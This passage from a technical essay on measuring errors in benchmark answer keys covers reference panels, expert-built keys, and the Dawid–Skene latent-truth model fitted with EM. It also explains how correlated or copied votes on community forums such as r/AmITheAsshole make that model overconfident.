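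*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of how much correlated errors can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. A test that detects 80% of true cases appears to detect 80% when researchers compare it with an imperfect reference test whose errors are independent. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every statistical correction tested performed poorly when the errors were correlated, as expected, because these methods assume uncorrelated errors.

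The best defence is to recruit panels, preferably more than one, that are unlikely to share the forum's habits. For a key meant to represent the general public, an auditor could compare the verdicts of older and younger adults, or of people who do and don't use Reddit. If the groups reject quite different keys, the error rate depends on who is asked, which the auditor could not have learned from a single panel.

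### Language models as the panel

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, but human labels are still needed to measure how often the models are wrong. Choi and colleagues calculated whether using a model judge takes fewer human labels than having people check the answers themselves. It did in only 6 of 56 pairings of one model's exam answers with another model as judge, and in none on a harder test with images. Many judges accepted most answers, which makes a judge look accurate when most answers are right but doesn't help much in finding the wrong ones.

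Santhoshkumar got better results. One audio model agreed with the human listener on 97.5% of the clips and relabelled the full set for $5.69. All seven models tested contradicted the listener on three clips, and a second listen showed that the models were right. But whether a Tamil sentence is complete is a fairly narrow question. On a benchmark of moral judgment, the judge may have the same leniency or harshness that the benchmark is supposed to detect, possibly learned from Reddit.

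### Experts as the source of the key

Builders could also skip the community and ask experts from the start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents an Anthropic benchmark built this way, which tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The benchmark has 92 comparisons over 50 proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

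Each entry in the key comes from one researcher. A pair of proposals qualified if that researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well an expert would do on the benchmark, they needed scores from researchers who had not helped make the entry. Often no such researcher had scored both proposals, so they took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal marked as the better one in the answer key. It did in 77% of the 85 comparisons without a tie. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

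The 77% figure is somewhat uncertain. Choosing at random which pairs to drop to meet the ten-appearance limit gave figures from 70% to 82%. Using only researchers who had scored both proposals raised the figure to 83%, but this check covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The 77% figure is also a rate of agreement, so either side could be wrong when they disagree. If the key and the other researchers were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. The key is probably more accurate than the other scores, since the people who wrote it were strongly confident and the other researchers didn't have to be. But if safety researchers all favor some kinds of project because they are fashionable, both could be less accurate than they look.

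Filtering raised agreement considerably. For proposals written for the same prompt, researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident researchers after discussion, and to 83% when a gap of two points was also required, though that left only 18 comparisons. Neither discussion nor strong confidence raised agreement much on its own. Agreement was 49% after discussion across all confidence levels, and 59% among strongly confident researchers before discussion.

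The filter also limits the key to cases where one expert saw a clear difference, so the 77% is weak evidence about the close calls that make up much of a reviewer's work. A community benchmark that kept only lopsided threads would have the same limitation.

Discussion probably helped because some disagreements were plain mistakes. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements from the transcripts. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% to giving different weight to things like importance and novelty. An audit panel could also use discussion to catch misreadings, as long as everyone records a verdict first. But panellists who have talked to each other are no longer independent judges, so Baig and colleagues took their comparison scores from the other discussion pair.

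For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion. With four researchers on each of the 45 prompts, this took 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each comparison in the final benchmark. Even so, two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 entries (38 and 27), so the key depends heavily on their taste.

### Checking the items that models fail

A cheaper way to find errors is to check items where models' answers differ from the key. If dozens of models all miss an item, it may be very hard, or the key may be wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often the key is wrong in such cases, using 103 image classifiers and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. People have relabelled all the images twice, so Guo could compare each original label with the new ones.

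According to the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% had wrong labels. Only 11% of these 1,892 images had one correctly labelled object that no model could name, which is what a builder of hard benchmarks is looking for.

An auditor who wants to fix errors should clearly start with these images, but they give a terrible estimate of the overall error rate. Guo relates the two rates with the formula

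θ = πc / f

where θ is the error rate among the failed items, π the error rate in the whole set, f the share of items that the models fail and c the share of all errors that are among those items. The failed images were 3.8% of the set, so c is about 0.21. Even this very productive search would have found only about a fifth of the wrong labels, because at least one classifier gave the wrong answer in the key for each of the rest.

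On a new benchmark the auditor knows f and can measure θ, but π and c are both unknown. Suppose all the models fail the same 100 of the 1,000 posts in the invented benchmark, and the panel finds that 50 of those keys are wrong. The 50% error rate applies only to those 100 posts. Nobody has checked the other 900, so strictly the auditor knows only that between 50 and 950 of the 1,000 keys are wrong. Choi and colleagues call this problem verification bias, a term from medicine, where doctors often run the definitive test only on patients who already look ill.

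The solution is to check a random sample of the other posts too, and weight each group's error rate by the group's size. If about 8.3% of the keys in the invented sample from the other 900 were wrong, the overall estimate would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 8.3%, or about 12.5%. The auditor can still sample the failed posts at a much higher rate, as Lin and colleagues do with their uncertain groups, but every post needs some chance of selection because weighting can't correct for posts that had none.

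The number of errors such a search finds also varies between datasets. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that a model failed, and the relabelling found that 32% of its ImageNet images had no correct answer in the key. ImageNet-A was built in a similar way, but one person who labelled 200 sampled images blind found an error rate of 10%, no higher than in ImageNet itself. That person marked 60 of the images as unclear, and the rate would be 7% if all of those were counted as correct and 37% if all were counted as wrong. Guo also used two AI models as judges, and together they caught only one of the errors the person found in ImageNet-A. Even the two human relabellings of ImageNet disagreed about whether the label was right on 14% of images.

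Disagreement is likely to be a bigger problem for moral verdicts than for photographs. Guo's closest comparison is VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures whose key is the most common answer among ten people. Fewer than half of the ten gave that answer on 19% of all the questions. The share rose to 66% among questions that all six tested models failed. Searching r/AmITheAsshole for posts that models failed would probably also turn up many divided threads, where five panellists may be too few to tell a wrong key from a close vote.

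## Estimating key error without a trusted sample: the Dawid–Skene model

A reference panel costs money, whereas a forum thread already contains verdicts from dozens of people. If some of them are more reliable than others, their pattern of agreement helps show which ones. A latent-truth model treats the true answer to each item as unobserved and uses this pattern to infer it from the answers of many fallible judges.

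The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. Clinicians who question the same patient can record different answers, and often nobody can establish which was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the right answers. Researchers now use the model mainly to combine labels from paid online workers and, increasingly, from language models.

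### The model

The model has three sets of unknowns: the true answer to each post, the share of posts with each true answer, and one confusion matrix per judge. With two possible answers, a judge's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole matrix. On r/AmITheAsshole, the judges would be the commenters, each of whom votes on only some of the posts.

The model's central assumption is conditional independence, meaning that given the true answer to a post, one judge's error gives no information about another's. People who read each other's comments before voting can easily break this assumption. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) classes the model as naive Bayes, a family of methods that multiply the evidence from each source as if the sources were independent given the true answer.

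The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed votes, is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(k, vᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of posts whose true answer is k, vᵢⱼ is judge j's vote on post i, and Cⱼ(k, v) is the probability that judge j votes v when the true answer is k. For each possible true answer, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the votes a post received. It adds up the results because the true answer is unknown, then multiplies these sums across posts. Fitting the model means finding the shares πₖ and matrices Cⱼ that make the actual votes most probable.

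A judge has the same matrix for every post, so the model makes no allowance for hard posts.

### Expectation–maximisation

If the true answers were known, estimating the matrices would only take counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true answer. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

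1. Give each post a starting probability of "at fault". This can be the share of its votes that were "at fault", or simply 1 or 0 according to the majority.
2. Estimate the share of at-fault posts and every judge's matrix, using the probabilities as partial counts.
3. Recalculate each post's probability of "at fault" from these estimates and the votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing. The implementation in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood changes by less than a millionth.

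As an example of partial counts, suppose a commenter has voted on four posts whose current probabilities of "at fault" are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The commenter voted "at fault" on the first two and "not at fault" on the others. The four posts count as 1.9 at-fault posts, and the commenter identified 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 of them, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.5/1.9, or 79%. They also count as 2.1 posts that are not at fault, of which the commenter identified 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so the estimated specificity is 1.6/2.1, or 76%.

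Step 3 is easiest to follow on a single post. Suppose that 40% of posts are truly at fault and that three judges have voted as follows (all figures invented):

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Vote | Chance of this vote if at fault | Chance of this vote if not at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | At fault | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | Not at fault | 0.3 | 0.9 |
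| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | At fault | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Multiplying down each column, and by the share of posts of that kind, gives

At fault: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0648

Not at fault: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.0432

The new probability of "at fault", called the posterior, is 0.0648/(0.0648 + 0.0432), or 0.60. The vote was two to one for "at fault", but C is barely more accurate than a coin toss, and B's vote is three times as likely if the poster is not at fault.

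The model can also go against the majority. If A had voted "not at fault" and B and C "at fault", the posterior probability of "at fault" would be 0.47. A misses only one at-fault post in ten, so a "not at fault" vote from A is strong evidence that the poster is not at fault.

### From posteriors to a key error rate

If the key's answer to a post has a posterior of 0.60, the key has a 40% chance of being wrong about that post. Averaging these chances gives an estimate for the whole key:

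expected key error rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

where N is the number of posts and qᵢ is the posterior of the key's answer to post i. In the invented benchmark, if the posteriors averaged 0.80 over the "at fault" entries and 0.95 over the "not at fault" entries, the estimate would be 12.5%.

Judges A, B and C show where such a figure comes from. If they voted on another 1,000 invented posts, and the key recorded their majority, the model would predict these results:

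| Votes of A, B, C | Posts | Posterior of "at fault" | Key | Expected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At fault, at fault, at fault | 156 | 0.97 | At fault | 4.8 |
| At fault, at fault, not | 108 | 0.93 | At fault | 7.2 |
| At fault, not, at fault | 108 | 0.60 | At fault | 43.2 |
| Not, at fault, at fault | 36 | 0.47 | At fault | 19.2 |
| At fault, not, not | 108 | 0.40 | Not at fault | 43.2 |
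| Not, at fault, not | 40 | 0.28 | Not at fault | 11.2 |
| Not, not, at fault | 180 | 0.04 | Not at fault | 7.2 |
| Not, not, not | 264 | 0.02 | Not at fault | 4.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 140.8 |

The expected key error rate is 14.1%. Replacing the majority vote with the model's most probable answer changes only the 36 posts where A disagreed with both B and C, and lowers the expected number of errors from 140.8 to 138.4. The model hardly improves the key in this example, but it shows where the errors are likely to be. More than half of the expected errors are on posts where A voted "at fault" and B did not, whichever way C voted, so an auditor with a small budget should oversample those posts.

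All of this depends on the model being right, because the calculation never compares the posteriors with a judgment from outside the votes. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, using six datasets with both crowd labels and expert answers. On RTE, where workers decide whether one sentence follows from another, about 7% of the Dawid–Skene labels were wrong, and the posteriors were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. If this gap is all overconfidence, averaging the posteriors would have given an estimated error rate of about 0.5%.

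On a set of film reviews, the same calculation would give about 2% when 8.5% of the labels were wrong. If judges share some of their mistakes, we would expect the model to be overconfident, because it counts each repeated mistake as independent evidence. An expected key error rate from the model alone is therefore probably an underestimate.

### Why the model needs three judges

A model is identifiable if an unlimited supply of data would pin down its unknowns. With only two judges, the Dawid–Skene model isn't.

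Suppose the poster is truly at fault in half of all posts, and an answer key and one outside judge agree on 68% of posts. This would happen if each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). It would also happen if the key is always right and the judge is right 68% of the time, or the other way round. The key's error rate could therefore be 0%, 20% or 32%, and the expected table of votes would be exactly the same in all three cases.

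A third judge resolves this. In the simple case where each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of post, let a and b be the accuracies of judges A and B. Their agreement rate satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Write x for the left-hand side. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to solve for three accuracies:

(2a − 1)² = x(A,B) × x(A,C) / x(B,C)

If A and B agree on 68% of posts, and C agrees with each of them on 62%, the values of x are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24. Then 2a − 1 is 0.6, so A is right 80% of the time. The same formula gives 80% for B and 70% for C. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of this formula to get starting values for this simple case.

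The model has more unknowns when each judge has a separate sensitivity and specificity. With two judges there are five (two for each judge, plus the share of at-fault posts), but the votes give only three free frequencies, because the four possible vote combinations have frequencies that add up to one. With three judges there are seven unknowns and seven free frequencies.

Having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite a model with three true classes and four yes-or-no judges. It has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but infinitely many solutions can fit the same data. With two classes, three conditionally independent judges are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which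 Allman and colleagues extend to many other models.

One exception is a judge who guesses at random, so that their sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. This judge adds no information, which leaves only two useful judges. Real judges rarely guess exactly at random, but one who comes close, like C in the worked update, can make the estimates very unstable even though the model is technically identifiable.

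Researchers sometimes fit the model to two judges anyway. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used it to combine two language models' labels for 35,361 code comments. One of their tasks had six categories, which means 65 unknowns and only 35 free frequencies. EM still returns an answer then, but the answer depends on the starting point or on information from outside the votes.

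Even with many judges, two solutions always remain. The formula for A's accuracy gives the square of 2a − 1, so accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70% fit the agreement rates no better than 20%, 20% and 30%. The full model has the same symmetry, which statisticians call label swapping. Swapping "at fault" and "not at fault" changes the share of at-fault posts from 40% to 60%, and A's sensitivity and specificity from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.1, but the predicted votes stay the same.

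The usual way to choose between the two solutions is to assume that judges do better than chance. Zhang and colleagues divide the judges into three groups and assume that, on average, each group gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which doesn't require every judge to do better than chance. Wullschleger and colleagues start their related models from the majority vote and argue that the labels would probably flip only if more than half of them were wrong.

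For a community key, "better than chance" is an assumption about how the commenters relate to the target judgment, and it can't be tested using the votes. It also rules out only the mirror-image solution, in which the labels are swapped. If the commenters agree on a local custom, the model will infer that custom, even if the builders had a different target in mind.

### Judges with few votes

Paid workers in published datasets often label more than a hundred items each, but forum commenters judge far fewer. In the data that Plepi and colleagues used, commenters averaged about 3.5 verdicts each, and the roughly 91,000 who gave five or fewer averaged about 1.7, which is too few to estimate a person's sensitivity and specificity.

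Maximum likelihood works badly in such cases. If a commenter voted "not at fault" on each of the few posts where that is the inferred truth, their estimated specificity is 100%. A single "at fault" vote from them then makes the posterior probability of "at fault" 1, however everyone else voted.

A Bayesian prior prevents this by adding imaginary votes to each judge's record. With a Beta(α, β) prior on sensitivity, a judge who caught r of n at-fault posts gets the estimate

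(α + r) / (α + β + n)

With α = 7 and β = 3, two correct votes out of two give 9/12, or 75%, instead of 100%. After 200 votes the prior would make little difference.

In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues tested a version of the model with such priors. It was only 0 to 0.34 percentage points more accurate than the original on four datasets. But the workers in those datasets averaged between 112 and 235 answers each, so a prior had little to correct. These tests therefore don't rule out a much larger gain on forum data.

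Pooling estimates the prior from the data. Wullschleger and colleagues' models treat each judge's ability as a draw from a common distribution and estimate its mean and spread along with the other parameters. A judge with few votes gets an estimate close to the average, and having more votes lets the estimate move further from it. Another method sorts judges into groups and assumes that members of a group have similar confusion matrices. It did as well as the original model on three of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues used, but on the fourth, which asked how relevant documents were to a topic, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 61% for the original model.

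A cruder model gives each judge one accuracy for all answers. On the same document task, a model of this type was right 48% of the time, compared with 54% for majority vote. A single accuracy also can't show whether a judge favours one verdict. In another of the datasets, workers comparing product listings were good at recognising different products, because one discrepancy was enough, but often failed to recognise identical ones. A forum that is too hard on posters would have a similar imbalance.

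The number of possible answers also matters, because on a rating scale with K points each judge's matrix has K(K − 1) free entries, or 20 for a five-point scale. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a model for language-model judges that uses the order of the scale and needs only five numbers per judge. Ahn proves that the Dawid–Skene model needs several times as many items for the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. Once a builder has merged the forum's tags into two verdicts, however, both models have two numbers per judge and this advantage disappears.

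### Better starting points

Each round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a low one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that this makes the quality of EM's solutions hard to characterise in general. The simplest precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

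Zhang and colleagues developed a starting point for EM with a mathematical guarantee. They split the judges at random into three groups and average the votes within each group, so that the groups act like the three judges in the identifiability argument. They measure how the averages vary together, two groups at a time and all three at once. A spectral method breaks these measurements down into their underlying components to recover each group's average confusion matrix. They use these averages to calculate a confusion matrix for each judge, and start EM from those matrices.

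With enough judges and items, this procedure labels every item correctly with high probability after a single round of EM. The number of judges it needs depends on how much their votes differ between the two kinds of post. The proof's requirement for the number of items is less practical because it grows with the inverse 13th power of a measure of how strongly the groups' votes vary together, so halving that measure multiplies the requirement by 8,192. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Zhang and colleagues suggest it could be improved.

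In their experiments, the majority vote was nearly as good a starting point as the spectral method. They simulated 100 judges of varying quality who each labelled about a fifth of 1,000 items. The final error rate was 7.64% from the spectral start and 7.65% from the majority vote, compared with 18.85% for the majority vote alone. On five real datasets, the error rates from the two starts differed by at most about one percentage point, and neither start was consistently better.

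Zhang and colleagues also prove that with too few informative judges, every method mislabels a sizeable share of items, however many items there are. In the three-judge example, someone who knew all the matrices exactly would still expect to mislabel 13.8% of items. Collecting more posts improves the estimates of the judges, but reducing the error rate below this level requires more or better judges per post.

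### Anchoring on a small trusted sample

An auditor who has a reference panel's verdicts on some posts can add them to the model. In step 3 of the algorithm, the probability for each of those posts stays fixed at 1 or 0. In step 2, those posts count towards the judges' matrices like any others.

Zheng and colleagues found that this generally improved the remaining labels as the share of known answers grew, though it made little difference on a dataset with 20 votes per item. When they used known answers only to set each worker's starting values, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene model changed by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. With many votes per item, the known answers apparently added little to what the model could estimate from the votes alone.

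A trusted sample is more useful for correcting the overall level of the posteriors. In *Weakly Supervised Quantum Error Mitigation*, Tousi and DeSouza (2026) fitted the model to simple rules that vote on whether a quantum computer has misread one of its bits. The model estimates how common errors are from these votes alone, so if the rules collectively flag too many errors, its estimate will be too high. Tousi and DeSouza corrected the probabilities using a small set of cases with known outcomes, which rescaled them without changing the order of the cases. They also removed rules that always voted the same way, because such rules can allow the model to fit an arbitrary split.

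If commenters on r/AmITheAsshole all judged too harshly, they would cause the same problem, and a panel's verdicts could correct it in the same way. An auditor could also correct the model's estimate of the key error rate directly. Suppose the model estimates that 7% of keys are wrong across all 1,000 posts in the invented benchmark and 7.5% across the 200 audited posts, where the panel finds that 12.5% are wrong. The model's estimate is 5 points too low on the audited posts, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 12%. This estimate is more precise than the audit alone only if the model is reasonably good at predicting which keys the panel will reject.

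### Comparisons with majority vote

Published tests usually ask how many labels each method gets wrong. Here are results from Zheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, with the model started from the majority vote in the latter:

| Task | Source | Votes per item | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid–Skene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are two products the same? | Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 10.3% | 6.3% |
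| Is a tweet positive about a company? | Zheng and colleagues | 20 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| How relevant is a document? | Zheng and colleagues | 4.9 | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| How adult is a website? | Zheng and colleagues | 8.4 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Bird species | Zhang and colleagues | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | Zhang and colleagues | 10 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | Zhang and colleagues | 4.6 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
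| Dog breeds | Zhang and colleagues | 9.1 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | Zhang and colleagues | 5.8 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

The model made fewer errors on eight of the nine tasks and tied on the other. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods and found that none was consistently the best, but the Dawid–Skene model and two close relatives generally did best at choosing among fixed answers. Models that also estimated the difficulty of each item took longer to run and were not noticeably more accurate.

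Wullschleger and colleagues found smaller gains in their more recent tests. The model raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.694 to 0.771 on music genres, from 0.812 to 0.843 on animals that look alike, and from 0.889 to 0.915 on film reviews. The improvement on RTE, from 0.917 to 0.929, could be due to chance. On one set of photographs with about 51 labels each, the majority was already right 99% of the time, and the model did not improve on it.

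On another set of photographs, with three labels each, the model was slightly worse than the majority vote (0.908 against 0.912). With ten categories, each annotator's matrix has 90 free entries, but annotators gave only about 200 labels each on average, so the matrices were probably too imprecise to help.

The gains in these tests are largest where judges differ most in accuracy. The standard deviation of annotators' accuracy was 24 percentage points on the music task and about 6 on both sets of photographs. On the music task, the average annotator was more accurate than the majority vote (73% against 70%), which can happen when a few poor annotators label many of the items. The same could happen on a forum where a few frequent commenters give most of the verdicts, but only if those commenters are unusually bad at matching the target judgment.

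None of these tasks involved judging whether somebody had behaved badly, and most had an answer that an expert could confirm. The website ratings probably depended more than most on the judges' own standards, and the model did not improve results there. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of an annotator's ability can be biased against people with valid minority views. On a moral question, the model will rate a commenter who regularly dissents for good reasons as unreliable.

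## Why latent-truth models can fail on community votes

Most published tests of the Dawid–Skene model used workers who labelled items separately. Forum commenters read each other's verdicts, share customs and choose which posts to judge. This can violate the model's assumptions and usually makes its posteriors too confident.

### Copying

In the three-judge example, A and C voted "at fault", B voted "not at fault", and the posterior probability of "at fault" was 0.60. Suppose C never read the post and simply repeated A's verdict. C's vote then adds no information, so the calculation should leave it out:

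At fault: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108

Not at fault: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108

The posterior falls to 0.50.

If C copies A on every post, fitting the model makes things worse. Independent judges who sometimes make mistakes would occasionally disagree, but A and C never do, so the best fit treats A's verdicts as the truth. It gives A and C perfect confusion matrices and raises the posterior of "at fault" to 1. B's estimated sensitivity drops from 70% to 55% and specificity from 90% to 85%, because the model is now scoring B against A's verdicts. The majority of the three votes always matches A's verdict, so the model's expected error rate for a majority-vote key is zero, even though A is wrong on 16% of posts.

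Few commenters copy others this completely. More often they lean towards what they have read, as participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment did when they saw how Reddit had split. This makes commenters' errors partly correlated.

### The effective number of voters

If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the average of n votes is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

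independent votes. With 400 votes and a correlation of 0.05, this is 400/20.95, or about 19. More votes would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

Suppose 55% of the 400 votes are "at fault". If the votes were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, and the majority would be two standard errors from a tie. If correlation between votes leaves only 19 effective votes, the standard error is 11.4 points, so the 55% could easily have come from a forum that leans the other way.

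Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items whose key was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

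The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than majority vote on these items (70.7%). On three other datasets, it did between 0.1 points worse and 0.8 points better. Correlated errors seem to have removed most of the model's usual advantage over majority vote.

Kohli also estimated that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, and suggested that the problem is specific to language models. This comparison unfairly favors people. The human labels were drawn at random from the 100 annotations on each item, so members of these simulated panels could not copy each other, and the same annotators had set the key. Commenters in a thread can copy each other, so they could do much worse.

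The effective number of independent judges also doesn't measure how accurate the majority is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared groups of language models that judged which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were worth 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of eleven models was worth 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also found that when shared errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse.

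In extreme cases, assuming independence can reverse the answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges, two of whom usually vote together. When those two disagree and the third judge sides with one of them, a calculation that assumes independence and uses each judge's correct error rates gives the answer with two votes a probability of 0.968. The true probability is 0.038. The example shows that such a reversal is possible, but it provides little evidence about typical cases, because these votes would occur on only about one item in 400 and two of the judges are worse than chance.

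Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges does not always help. In their setting, each item has one of two true answers and every judge is better than chance, but for one of those answers the judges tend to vote the same way, sometimes wrongly. If half the items have that true answer and the judges collectively get a fifth of them wrong, a method that assumes judges vote independently will get about 10% of all items wrong, however many judges vote.

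### Consensus and truth

Copying is not the only way for many people to make the same mistake. They may all have learned the same custom.

Suppose each of the 1,000 posts in the invented benchmark has 50 commenters, and the forum's customs differ from the wider public's on 125 posts. Each commenter independently votes with the forum's view 80% of the time, so a typical thread splits 40 to 10. On such a thread, a latent-truth model gives the forum's view a posterior of practically 1. It therefore estimates that the answer key's error rate is close to zero, although the rate is 12.5% when measured against the public's verdicts.

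The model estimates the forum's view correctly and fits the votes perfectly. Given the forum's view of a post, the commenters' errors are independent. If the public's verdict is treated as the truth instead, each commenter is right 72.5% of the time, and any two commenters' errors have a correlation of about 0.20, because most commenters are wrong on the same 125 posts. Whether the votes are conditionally independent therefore depends on which judgment is treated as the truth.

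No analysis of the votes alone can detect this kind of error, however many posts it covers. If a second public agreed with the forum on all 1,000 posts, the commenters would still have cast the same votes, so any calculation based on those votes would give the same result for both publics. But the answer key's error rate would be 12.5% for the first public and zero for the second.

Votes can sometimes show that a forum is divided. If a tenth of the commenters had the public's customs, they would tend to dissent on the same 125 posts, and a model that allows for several groups might find them. But its results still wouldn't show whether the dissenters or the majority matched the target.

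### Missing identities and missing votes

The Dawid–Skene model requires a record of who cast each vote, but Reddit shows only a comment's total score. An evaluator who has only totals could assume that all voters have the same sensitivity and specificity, but this can produce near-certainty from a close vote. Suppose both rates are 80%, half of all posters are at fault, and a thread splits 210 to 190 in favor of "at fault". Each extra "at fault" vote multiplies the odds by four, so a lead of 20 votes gives odds of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, that the poster is at fault.

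Most people would call that thread a near tie. The model has no way to represent a near tie, because it assumes that about 320 of the 400 votes will be on the same side in every thread. Scaling the evidence down to 19 effective votes is a crude correction, but it would reduce the odds to just under four to one, which is much more believable.

Comments come with usernames, but most commenters judge too few posts to estimate their error rates well. They also rarely judge the same post twice. Goglia and colleagues found that only 1% of users came back after the official verdict to give a new judgment. They use this to justify treating the judgments as independent, but that doesn't follow, because someone who comments only once may have read many other comments first.

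Commenters also choose their threads, and the model doesn't account for readers who stay silent. This is harmless only if people's decision to comment is unrelated to the verdict they would give. Suppose 40% of readers find a poster at fault, and these readers are twice as likely to comment as the others. They will write 57% of the verdicts, so the majority of comments will contradict the majority of readers. If this happens on many posts, the model will learn the views of the readers who are more inclined to criticize.

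### Allowing for difficult posts

The model gives each judge the same error rates on every post, although some posts are harder than others. If many people are wrong on the hard posts, their errors will be correlated even if nobody copies anyone.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, deals with this by giving each question a difficulty. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, sets the probability that a judge is right at

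σ(θ − β)

where θ is the judge's ability, β is the difficulty of the item, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. GLAD, a model from 2009, uses σ(θ × eᵞ) instead, where a higher γ means an easier item.

On very hard posts, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50% in GLAD but can approach zero in the Rasch model, so most people can be wrong about a post. For example, in the Rasch model, a judge with an ability of 1 has a 12% chance of being right on a post with a difficulty of 3.

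The votes on one post may not show whether it is easy or misleading. If every judge has an ability of 1, an 80–20 split fits an easy post on which the majority is right (difficulty β = −0.39) exactly as well as a hard post on which the majority is wrong (β = 2.39). The model can distinguish these cases only if judges differ in ability and the better judges are in the minority. It estimates ability from votes on other posts, so a custom shared across the forum would still lead to wrong estimates.

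Wullschleger and colleagues tested the Rasch model and two extensions without giving them the correct answers. One extension lets items differ in how sharply they separate good judges from bad ones, and the other also allows for lucky guesses. They compared the estimates with those from the same models fitted using the correct answers. Ability estimates matched well on five of the six datasets. Difficulty estimates were less reliable, and the guessing rate was the hardest to recover. Models of this type inferred the labels best on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins.

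Difficulty may also explain only a small part of the correlation. When Kohli grouped items into three levels of difficulty, the grouping accounted for 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Ten levels accounted for 13.5%. Kohli based the levels on how much people disagreed, which may be a poor guide to what is difficult for language models.

### When blame comes in degrees

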